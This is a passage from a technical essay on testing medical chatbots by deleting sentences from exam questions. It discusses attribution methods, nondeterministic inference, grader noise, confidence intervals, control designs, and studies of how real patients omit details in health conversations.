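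Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and summarisation with two small open models, and reported that 32 random deletions matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. Leave-one-out directly measures the damage from removing each sentence, so no method can beat it at finding the single sentence whose removal does the most damage. Any advantage over it must come from predicting the effect of removing several sentences together.

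The formula in step 4 can't represent "either A or B", though. Fitting a simplified version to the sensible model's results on all eight subsets, with ordinary least squares and without the conversion in step 3, gives

predicted result = −1/4 + 1/4 (if A is present) + 1/4 (if B is present) + 3/4 (if C is present)

A and B now have positive weights, which is an improvement on leave-one-out. But when only C is left, the formula predicts 1/2 and the true result is 0, so the formula underestimates the effect of removing both descriptions of the location by half.

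Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that repeated information might cause this kind of error. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions and checking how well the formula predicts their results. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the problem by running ContextCite on long documents with 128 random deletions. When a document contained a second copy of the fact that answered a question, the correct block of text received about a third of the score it got in documents without a copy. Its average rank among the blocks fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Short exam questions have fewer places to repeat a fact, but the rash question repeats one within eight sentences.

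Redundancy can also make a safety check fail. *One Fact, Many Places* describes a method that masks the region of a document the model cited and makes the model abstain if its answer doesn't change. The rationale is that an unchanged answer must have come from somewhere else. But if the document repeats the fact outside the masked region, the method would reject a well-supported answer.

Other methods include combinations of parts in the formula itself. *SPEX* (2025) notes that the computation required by popular methods for scoring interactions among up to d parts grows at least as fast as n^d, where n is the number of parts. It avoids much of this computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In an experiment with its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), a formula with interactions identified significantly more influential inputs than a LASSO formula without them. That experiment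 used 8n log₂ n random deletions, which would be about 270 for ten sentences and 470 for fifteen. Compared with testing every subset, this saves a modest number of tests for a short exam question and a very large number for a long one.

### Making single deletions cheaper

*AttriBoT* takes the opposite approach and keeps the leave-one-out score while reducing the cost of calculating it. Testing every sentence is affordable for an exam question but slow for a long document. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

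- **Reusing calculations.** The text before a deleted sentence is the same in every version, so the model's internal calculations for it don't have to be repeated. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made the process about 1.6 times faster.
- **Testing paragraphs first.** The method deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effect, and tests single sentences only within them. With ten paragraphs, it might keep two.
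- **Using a smaller model.** A related model with fewer parameters calculates the scores for the large model's reply. For Llama with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter relative had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, and those from a 1-billion-parameter relative 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. They don't help it detect redundancy, and testing paragraphs first can make it worse at doing so. Suppose a long medical record gives the location of a rash in two different paragraphs. Deleting either paragraph changes nothing, so both may score near zero and drop out before the sentence stage. The method would then test single sentences in a text that no longer supports the answer. If both statements were in one paragraph, deleting it would reveal their joint importance, but the sentence stage would still give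 each a score near zero.

Liu and colleagues found that the effect of deleting a paragraph was close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences. The correlation was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. This suggests that redundancy within paragraphs was seldom a serious problem there. But most passages in such a collection have little influence on the answer, so the overall correlation could be high even if the sum were badly wrong for a few paragraphs. The comparison also doesn't cover facts repeated in different paragraphs.

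Both tools require the probability of a fixed reply. *Context Dependence and Reliability* points out that services that offer a model only through an API typically don't provide this in full. Someone testing a commercial chatbot can still delete random groups of sentences, but has to grade each new reply.

### When the effects do not add up

Two parts of an input interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. *MetaphorPrompt2* (Patel, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example, although it removes parts of an instruction rather than sentences of a question. The prompt guides GPT-4o through five steps to extract causal links between genes, proteins and other molecules from the titles of biomedical papers. The complete prompt had an F1 of 0.791 on 400 titles.

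The table shows the F1 score after removing two steps, alongside two predictions calculated from removing each step alone. The first prediction adds the two losses. The second assumes that removing a step lowers the score by the same proportion whether or not the other step is present.

| Steps removed | Actual F1 | Predicted by adding losses | Predicted by multiplying proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
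| Context and named entities | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.619 |
| Metaphor and context | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.548 |
| Metaphor and named entities | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.537 |
| Direct interactions and causal links | 0.418 | 0.246 | 0.340 |

The last pair shows the clearest interaction. Removing both steps lowered the score by 0.373, well below the 0.545 total from removing each step separately. Removing the causal-links step lowered the score by 0.28 when the prompt also asked for direct interactions, but by only 0.11 when it didn't, probably because the causal-links step uses the list of interactions from the earlier step.

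Patel and colleagues conclude that the steps depend on each other, which fits these figures. But in their methods section they describe the sign of such dependence as a joint loss *greater* than the sum of the single losses, while every joint loss they report is smaller. When parts depend on each other, the joint loss is smaller than the sum because removing one leaves the other with less to contribute. The dog's weight and dose per kilogram are the extreme case, where each single loss is 1 and the joint loss is also 1. The joint loss is greater than the sum when parts can replace each other, as with the location of the rash, where each single loss is 0 and the joint loss is 1.

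Whether the other three pairs interact depends on the scale of measurement. The losses from deleting each sentence alone don't sum to the loss from deleting both, but multiplying the proportions of the score that remain after each deletion predicts the actual score to within 0.005. *AttriBoT* uses logarithms, which turn this multiplication into addition. If each of two deletions halves the probability of a reply and together they reduce it to a quarter, their logarithmic scores add up exactly, but on the ordinary scale the deletions would seem to interact. A claim that two sentences interact should therefore specify the scale.

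### Keeping only a few sentences

The reverse test removes most of the text and checks whether the model still makes the same decision. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features, such as words, that leads a model to the same decision with the rest masked. The method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss does the least harm, until none are left. It then restores them in reverse order until the decision returns. With ten sentences as the features, finding the first subset takes 55 queries, while testing every subset would take 1,024.

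The method then sets the first subset aside and looks for another in what remains, repeating this until the remainder no longer supports the decision. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for a neural network to predict a high aroma rating. Single deletions would probably have made all three groups look unimportant.

The subsets can't overlap, however, so the method would miss one of the two sufficient subsets in the rash example, A with C and B with C. Once it has found one and set it aside, C is no longer available to form the other. The result would include one statement of the location and omit the other, without showing that they are interchangeable. A tester could solve this by repeating the search with C always present.

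A subset of the text that is sufficient for the model to reach its answer may not be sufficient for a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how small such a subset can be. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stays the same. In one example, a passage described how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money, and the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 78 to 91 per cent.

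Feng and colleagues gave the original questions to one group of people and the reduced questions to another. On questions about a passage, the first group had an F1 of 81 and the second had 32. On questions about an image, the first group's accuracy was 76 per cent and the second's was 41 per cent. The models gave the same answers to both versions because the reduction procedure stopped before an answer changed.

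Single deletions can expose some of these failures. One passage gave the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. The model kept its answer when only "Broncos" was deleted from the question, even though the question could then refer to either team. In other cases, the fault appears only after several harmless deletions, so a test that removes one item at a time cannot detect it.

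These results come from older models, which were small neural networks built for one task each. The procedure searched for the shortest text that would preserve an answer, so it shows that such texts exist but not that users are likely to write them. Feng and colleagues also lessened the problem by training the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. After this training, the average length of a shortened question about a passage rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on the normal questions didn't suffer.

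Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used the reverse test with more recent language models. The models had to choose between a real abstract and a version with altered results, and they were right 81 per cent of the time on average. They did much worse when they received only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must have used information from elsewhere in the abstract. The experiment doesn't identify which other sentences they needed, and several may have been interchangeable.

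### When a deletion breaks the text

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John, so the text loses a fact about Charlie and gains a false one about John. A flip might therefore be a correct response to the new text. The dangling "He" in the rash question is less of a problem because it could refer to only one man.

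Models can also react to changes that carry almost no information. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed single words from the text a model had written so far and recalculated its next word. In one case, deleting "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". Such a change doesn't necessarily alter the final answer. On school arithmetic problems, however, they suppressed one influential word per problem that the model had judged irrelevant, and the final answer changed in 23 per cent of the cases where they intervened. More of these changes were corrections than new errors. All four models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

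Deleting a word also moves every later word to an earlier position, which can affect the model's calculations. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues leave the word in place and set the model's stored internal values for it to zero. This fix is incomplete because the values for later words may already contain information about the zeroed word. When Jiang and colleagues used this method instead of deletion to choose which word to suppress, the choice was the same for more than 90 per cent of questions, so the shift in position was probably not a major source of error there.

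Repairs that work on the text itself are available to anyone, but each of them introduces another change:

| Repair | What it fixes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the neighbouring sentences | Dangling pronouns and abrupt transitions | Changes to sentences that the test was supposed to leave alone |
| Insert a marker such as "[sentence removed]" | The shift in meaning may be easier to notice | A hint that something is missing, which could make the model abstain |
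| Insert a neutral sentence | Length and position stay about the same | A possible distractor |
| Insert a sentence from another case | The text still resembles a case history | Facts that may contradict the rest |

The neurosurgery study showed that a single irrelevant sentence can harm performance, although the sentences it used were deliberately misleading. Luo and colleagues used the fourth kind of repair, swapping sentences between abstracts from the same branch of neuroscience. Accuracy fell significantly, but part of the drop could come from contradictions between the sentences rather than the loss of the original information.

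Even a blank isn't always neutral. Carter and colleagues compared replacing a feature with its average value and with zeros, and found that zeros affected their models' predictions more. In a medical text, it is especially important not to replace a finding with its normal value, because that adds a new fact. A doctor would use "no rash on the hands" differently from a description that didn't mention the hands.

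For exam questions, a tester can avoid most dangling pronouns by editing the full text before deleting anything. Replacing "He" with "The patient" throughout lets each sentence stand on its own. The tester then checks that the model still answers the edited question correctly and uses that version as the baseline, so that the full question and its variants share the same edits. Some dependencies will remain, such as "these symptoms" after the sentence listing them is deleted. If the answer flips both when a sentence is deleted and when a neutral one replaces it, broken prose becomes a less likely explanation, because the two versions are awkward in different ways.

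## Separating the effect of a deletion from chance

If a tester asks a chatbot the same full question twice and has both replies graded, the grades will sometimes differ, because the model answered differently or because a grader was stricter the second time. The share of questions whose grades differ is the noise floor, and only changes beyond that share count as an effect of the deletion. The Waterloo team did not measure how much of GPT-4's 39-point loss would have occurred without any deletion.

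### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Zada and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so in theory the same text should always have produced the same reply.

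In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds down to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still shift a model's probabilities slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run and trailed it by 46.64 to 46.65 per cent in another.

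Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes differences in the order of addition between identical requests to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and for speed its software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a request may land in a different batch each time.

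Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but someone testing a commercial chatbot can't install it on the provider's machines.

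Most differences in wording don't affect the grade. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small open model on 3,380 mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions at temperature zero. He compared fresh restarts with one another, and then with runs of the same questions in a different order:

| What changed | After a restart | After reordering the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the text | 24.6% | 29.0% |
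| The final answer | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| The grade (right or wrong) | 1.4% | 1.7% |

If half of the grades that changed after a restart went from right to wrong, the model lost about 0.8 per cent of its right answers. At the same rate, GPT-4 would lose about one of its 152 variants, and it passed the 60 per cent threshold by exactly one variant.

Other models may be noisier. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, compared with about 2 points for ordinary models of similar size. Reasoning models write much longer replies, so near-ties have more chances to occur. Calculating with more digits removed almost all the variation.

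Setting the temperature to zero also hides how close a model was to answering differently. Suppose a model answers "latex gloves" to the rash question 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At zero it gives that answer every time, and so does a model that gives it 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Removing a trivial sentence could change the first model's answer by lowering 55 per cent to 45, while removing an important one could lower the second model's 99 per cent to 60 and leave its answer the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

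### Graders who change their minds

A grader can also give the same reply two different labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this for language models that grade other models' work. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had flip rates of 13.3 and 13.9 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 2.8 and 7.9 per cent at a temperature of 0. Even at 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50 per cent on one of the 29 questions.

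No matching figure exists for the Waterloo assessors because none of them graded the same reply twice. They often disagreed with one another, so some would probably also have changed their own labels on a second grading. Under the unanimity rule, one changed label was enough to make a variant fail.

### Irrelevant text flips answers both ways

Repeating the unchanged question does not capture every kind of chance effect, because almost any edit can disturb a model a little, even one that removes no information. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this by placing about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words, made from random letters, in front of exam questions. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different pseudo-word passages. For each question they then calculated

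change = share of correct answers with the extra text − share without it

Averaging the changes over all questions gives the effect on overall accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Averaging their sizes without the plus or minus sign gives what they call instability. They also report the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most. These are some of the results, in percentage points except for the accuracy, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

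| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points in the worst tenth of questions, a loss offset by gains on others. Which questions got worse was almost unrelated from one model to another, and questions that other models flagged as ambiguous were no more affected than the rest, so a tester can't identify the fragile questions by reading them. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a noticeable effect. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

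Zhang and colleagues had already subtracted a noise floor from the last two columns. They estimated it by drawing random groups of answers to the unmodified questions and treating some groups as if their questions had included extra text. For GPT-5.5, the measured instability was 4.6 points, but this sham comparison alone produced 2.2 points. Without the correction, the extra text would have seemed almost twice as disruptive.

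These experiments added text instead of removing it, so their figures can't serve as a noise floor for deletions. They do show a bias in the Waterloo design. Because every answer starts out right, an edit that changes answers at random can produce losses but no gains. GPT-4.1's gains and losses on MMLU-Pro were about 2 points each. A test limited to the questions it had answered correctly would have recorded most of the losses and almost none of the gains, so the added text would have seemed harmful even though overall accuracy showed no harm.

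### How precise the Waterloo figures are

The intervals below are new arithmetic from the published counts, not results from the Waterloo papers. If p is the hold rate and n the number of variants, and if each variant is an independent observation, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A range calculated in this way will contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. GPT-4's hold rate of 61 per cent (92 of 152 variants) has a range of 53 to 68 per cent, so the true rate could be well below or well above the 60 per cent threshold. The rate for text-davinci-003, 64 per cent (36 of 56), has a range of 52 to 77 per cent. The two ranges overlap so much that the difference between the rates does not show which model was more stable.

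Both intervals are too narrow, because variants of the same question are not independent. They share most of their text, and a model that is sure of a diagnosis will probably keep it on all of them. The within-question correlation, ρ, expresses how strongly their results go together. At 0, the result on one variant reveals nothing about the others from the same question, and at 1 they all hold or all fail. With an average of m variants per question, the interval widens by a factor of about

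√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

GPT-4's 152 variants came from 29 questions, so m is 5.24. Since the paper does not report results by question, ρ has to be an assumption:

| Assumed ρ | Equivalent number of independent variants | 95% interval for GPT-4's hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 53–68% |
| 0.1 | 107 | 51–70% |
| 0.3 | 67 | 49–72% |
| 1 | 29 | 43–78% |

A ρ of 0.3 is reasonable, judging by Miller's analysis of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. Like a deletion test, MGSM contains several versions of each question, though its versions are translations. Accounting for this repetition made the margin of error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

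The 2023 figure is even less certain because 15 of its 56 variants came from the question about the man worried about his memory, and unequal numbers of variants per question widen the interval further. With a ρ of 0.3, the interval would run from about 42 to 86 per cent.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals of this type are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred observations, and recommends other methods. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, also gives 53 to 68 per cent for GPT-4 if the variants are independent, so the choice of formula matters much less here than the correlation between variants. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of assessors, and the hold rate ranged from 61 to 88 per cent depending on who they were.

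### What happens when only unanimous answers go forward

The selection of questions creates an error that a wider interval can't fix. Some of the 29 answers that passed the filter were presumably beyond dispute, while others were borderline and passed because all six assessors happened to be lenient. If the assessors graded the same answers again, some of the borderline ones would lose a vote. Other borderline answers that had missed unanimity would now gain it, but they couldn't offset those losses because the study had already excluded them.

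For example, suppose 24 answers always get unanimous approval and 20 borderline ones get it a quarter of the time. In the first grading, all 24 clear answers and about five borderline ones would pass, for a total of 29. If those 29 were graded a second time, the 24 would pass but only one or two of the five would. The hold rate would be about 87 per cent even though nobody had removed a sentence or asked the model again.

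Requiring six people to agree can make this effect much larger. Suppose that every answer is correct and that each assessor independently accepts a correct answer 92 per cent of the time. All six would then accept an answer 61 per cent of the time (0.92⁶), which is the same as GPT-4's hold rate after the deletions.

The match is a coincidence and does not explain the Waterloo result. In the imaginary case each assessor accepts 92 per cent of the answers, but the real assessors accepted only 80 per cent of the variants on average, and their judgements were far from independent. Their individual acceptance rates ranged from 69 to 88 per cent. If the six had judged independently, they would all have accepted about 26 per cent of the variants, or about 39, but they all accepted 92. Much of that correlation probably reflects the quality of the answers, since assessors tend to agree on plainly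 right or plainly wrong ones. The published totals can't show how often an assessor rejects a correct answer by chance, and measuring that would require a second grading of unchanged questions.

### A design with a control

A better experiment would treat the unchanged question as one more condition and put it through the same process as the variants:

1. **Select the questions, then set those grades aside.** The grades that decide which questions go forward should not also serve as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues followed the same principle when they used half of their runs to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the damage. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the loss in the worst tenth from 20.6 points to 12.0.
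2. **Ask the full question again several times.** The tester mixes these repeats with the variants, so that both meet the same server conditions. Rane recommends at least three runs, because pairs of identical runs in his experiment differed on as few as 25 questions and as many as 62. When he used the quietest pair as the noise floor, his test wrongly rejected a system that nobody had changed.
3. **Add a harmless edit.** A paraphrase that keeps every fact would show how often the model reacts to new wording alone. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, used paraphrased instructions in this way on tasks based on patient records, and found that more accurate models were not necessarily more stable. A clinician should check that each paraphrase keeps the medical content.
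4. **Grade everything blind.** Assessors receive the replies in random order without knowing which version of the question produced them. The original replies go back into the pile as well. Changes in their grades can come only from the assessors, which separates grading noise from variation in the model's answers.
5. **Compare within each question.** For every question, the tester subtracts the share of variants graded correct from the share of repeats graded correct, and averages the differences.

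Suppose the model answers every repeat correctly for 85 per cent of questions and every variant correctly for 61 per cent. The deletions then account for 24 points of the 39-point loss, and the other 15 would have occurred anyway. If the repeats also scored 61 per cent, the deletions would have had no measurable effect on average. This comparison gives every question equal weight, regardless of length.

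The last step also accounts for clustering, because each question contributes a single number. If s is the standard deviation of those numbers and there are 29 questions, the 95 per cent interval is the average difference ± 2.05 × s/√29. The multiplier is 2.05 rather than 1.96 because the number of questions is small. If s were 35 points, the margin would be about 13 points either way.

Adding the control to the 2025 study would have been practical. Five repeats of each of the 29 questions and a second grading of the original replies would have meant 174 more replies to grade, or 1,044 judgements on top of the 1,476. Paraphrases would have added more.

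Measuring the hold rate precisely would require a much larger study, and adding variants of the same few questions would help little. With a ρ of 0.3, a margin of 5 points would require about 160 questions that pass the filter. Since 31 per cent passed in 2025, the team would have had to start with more than 500. A smaller study is still useful if it allows an "inconclusive" result, as Rane's test does when the interval extends to both sides of its limit. Under that rule, GPT-4's result at 60 per cent would have been inconclusive.

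An average effect doesn't show which deletions mattered. If 5 per cent of answers flip by chance, about eight of the 152 variants would flip anyway. To attribute a flip to a particular deletion, a tester has to run that variant several times and compare the answers with those from repeated runs of the full question.

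## What people leave out, and what a pass means for high-stakes use

Studies of real users suggest that deleting one sentence from an exam question oversimplifies what happens when a patient forgets something. People often leave out several related details and describe the rest vaguely, but they may supply what is missing if the chatbot asks.

### The Oxford trial

The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026; preprint 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as if the problems were their own. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they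 had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions.

Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group of 301 people used whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the models succeeded, in per cent:

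| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

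GPT-4o's success at naming conditions fell by 29 points when participants, rather than researchers, described the problem. It fell by at least another 31 points between the chatbot's replies and the participants' final answers, because people often didn't adopt a correct suggestion. A sentence-ablation test could at best predict the first drop. Missing information doesn't fully explain even that drop, since some participants invited narrow replies by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

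Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of incomplete first messages is wide, from about 36 to 70 per cent.

One user with the gallstones scenario mentioned pain but not its location, severity or frequency, which would have helped to explain it. A sentence-ablation test would be unlikely to produce this message. If an exam question described the pain in one sentence, deleting that sentence would remove the pain as well as its details. If it gave each detail in a separate sentence, deleting one would still leave the other two.

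Another pair of conversations looks more like a single deletion. Two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which can cause all three symptoms that both users reported. Those symptoms were therefore good reason to recommend urgent care even without the missing fact, or at least to ask when the headache had started. The two messages also differed in wording, and with only one reply to each, the difference in advice could be due to chance.

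The participants had read a full description, so their task was more to choose what to pass on than to remember it. Real patients also have to notice their symptoms and find words for them. But someone in pain may describe it better than someone acting from a script. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer models' better exam scores would carry over to real users.

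### What real messages contain

Records of real conversations show how far exam questions are from ordinary use. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. The average user message was 24 tokens long, or roughly one or two short sentences. The rash question has eight sentences, so a tester would have to delete most of it to reach that length. (The average includes general questions such as "What is a vasectomy?", which need no case history.)

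Paruchuri and colleagues don't report how often users omitted something important, and an omission usually can't be detected from a log alone. They could identify some cases because the user supplied the detail later. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value, then mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and that nothing could be done about it.

*Dialoguing with algorithms*, an interview study of older adults with several illnesses, describes a participant who asked a chatbot what to eat for an illness, got a long list, and then remembered that diabetes ruled out some of the foods. Another participant could say only "I feel unwell" and couldn't explain further when the chatbot asked where and how. Deleting sentences from an exam question imitates the first participant's forgetting fairly well, but not the second's vagueness, because the remaining sentences are still precise.

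People do volunteer some facts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT logs, found explicit personal health information in 21 per cent of conversations. The most common kind was background, such as age, gender or occupation, that users gave to put a health question in context. So the mortuary student might mention his work unprompted, but a test that deletes each sentence once treats all omissions as equally likely.

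Users may be most likely to leave out an illness when their question doesn't seem to be about it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, with 3 or below counting as high-risk. It rated the replies in 5,657 of the conversations again after reading a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, because fasting or heavy lifting can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

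These ratings come from a model, not from observed injuries, and ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it replied. The rating model may also judge any advice more strictly after reading a list of illnesses. Scoring the same replies against an unrelated person's profile would measure that effect.

People can also leave out several related facts at once. In an invented example in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a person with heart failure follows a chatbot's general advice to drink more fluid, which doesn't account for their diuretic dose, kidney function or recent weight changes. Removing a whole category of information, as Lim and colleagues did, resembles this situation more closely than single deletions do. *MedClarify* (2026) used the same approach with six categories, including symptoms, laboratory tests and imaging,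 and also found that diagnostic accuracy fell.

Users also add misleading material, which deleting sentences cannot simulate. Kusa, Mosca and Lipani (2023), in *Dr LLM, what do I have?*, gave two older models, including GPT-4, short symptom descriptions in everyday language. Both listed the right disease as a possibility about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4's rate fell to 68 per cent when the user suggested one wrong disease and to 65 per cent when the user suggested two. Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work, in about 23 per cent of users' messages asking about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions and agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment.

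### Details that arrive later

Many conversations end after the first reply, so the patient never adds what they left out. In Paruchuri and colleagues' collection, 55 per cent of conversations consisted of one user message and one reply. In the patient logs analysed in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which cover 956 healthcare visits, the share was 81.5 per cent.

Whether people supply the missing detail depends partly on the chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had people discuss their own health questions with different versions of a Google model. The ordinary version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked no questions in 90 per cent of its first replies, while a version trained to seek context asked at least one specific question in 88 per cent.

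A model that asks for missing information may not get it if the user overlooks the question. In an early round of the study by Sayres and colleagues, one prototype asked questions for several turns before giving any answer, and all ten participants responded to them. In the next round, a prototype placed its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The final version put questions and answers in separate columns. Participants found it more helpful than the ordinary model, but the researchers measured satisfaction, not whether the medical information was right.

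*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) turns this kind of exchange into a test. A language model plays a patient who, as in the gallstones conversation, leaves out details. The patient first gives only the main complaint, and reveals its duration, location or severity only if the model being tested asks.

Supplying the missing fact later may not fully restore performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and school mathematics into pieces. A simulated user gave the main request first, then revealed at most one further piece per turn. Fifteen models averaged 90 per cent when they received everything at once and 65 per cent when they received it gradually. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a complete answer too early, and then rely on it even after new facts had contradicted it.

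Laban and Hayashi's tasks weren't medical, and simulated users can be a poor guide to real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did, and they did well on different scenarios. The size of Laban and Hayashi's drop therefore may not apply to patients, but a tester can look for the same problem by adding a second step to the sentence-ablation test. After the model has answered a variant, the tester supplies the missing sentence in the same conversation and checks whether the reply now matches the answer to the full question. A model whose answer changes when a fact is missing is much less dangerous if it corrects that answer once given the fact than if it keeps its first answer.

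### One failure in twenty

Suppose an exam question describes a woman with a bacterial chest infection and has 20 removable sentences. One of them says that penicillin once made her throat swell. Given the full text, model A recommends an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. It keeps this answer on 19 of the 20 variants, a hold rate of 95 per cent. When the allergy sentence is missing, it recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

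Amoxicillin might be a reasonable choice for the patient described in the shortened text. But a real patient who forgets to mention an allergy still has it, so a careful clinician would ask about allergies before prescribing. Under the Waterloo guidelines, asking would count as "incorrect", just like the dangerous prescription.

Model B, by comparison, responds with a question about allergies when the sentence is missing but gives vague, harmless replies to four other variants. The harm points below are invented for illustration, with 100 for recommending amoxicillin, 1 for a vague reply and 0 for a question.

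| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold rate | 19/20 (95%) | 15/20 (75%) |
| Reply without the allergy sentence | Recommends amoxicillin | Asks about allergies |
| Total harm over the 20 variants | 100 | 4 |
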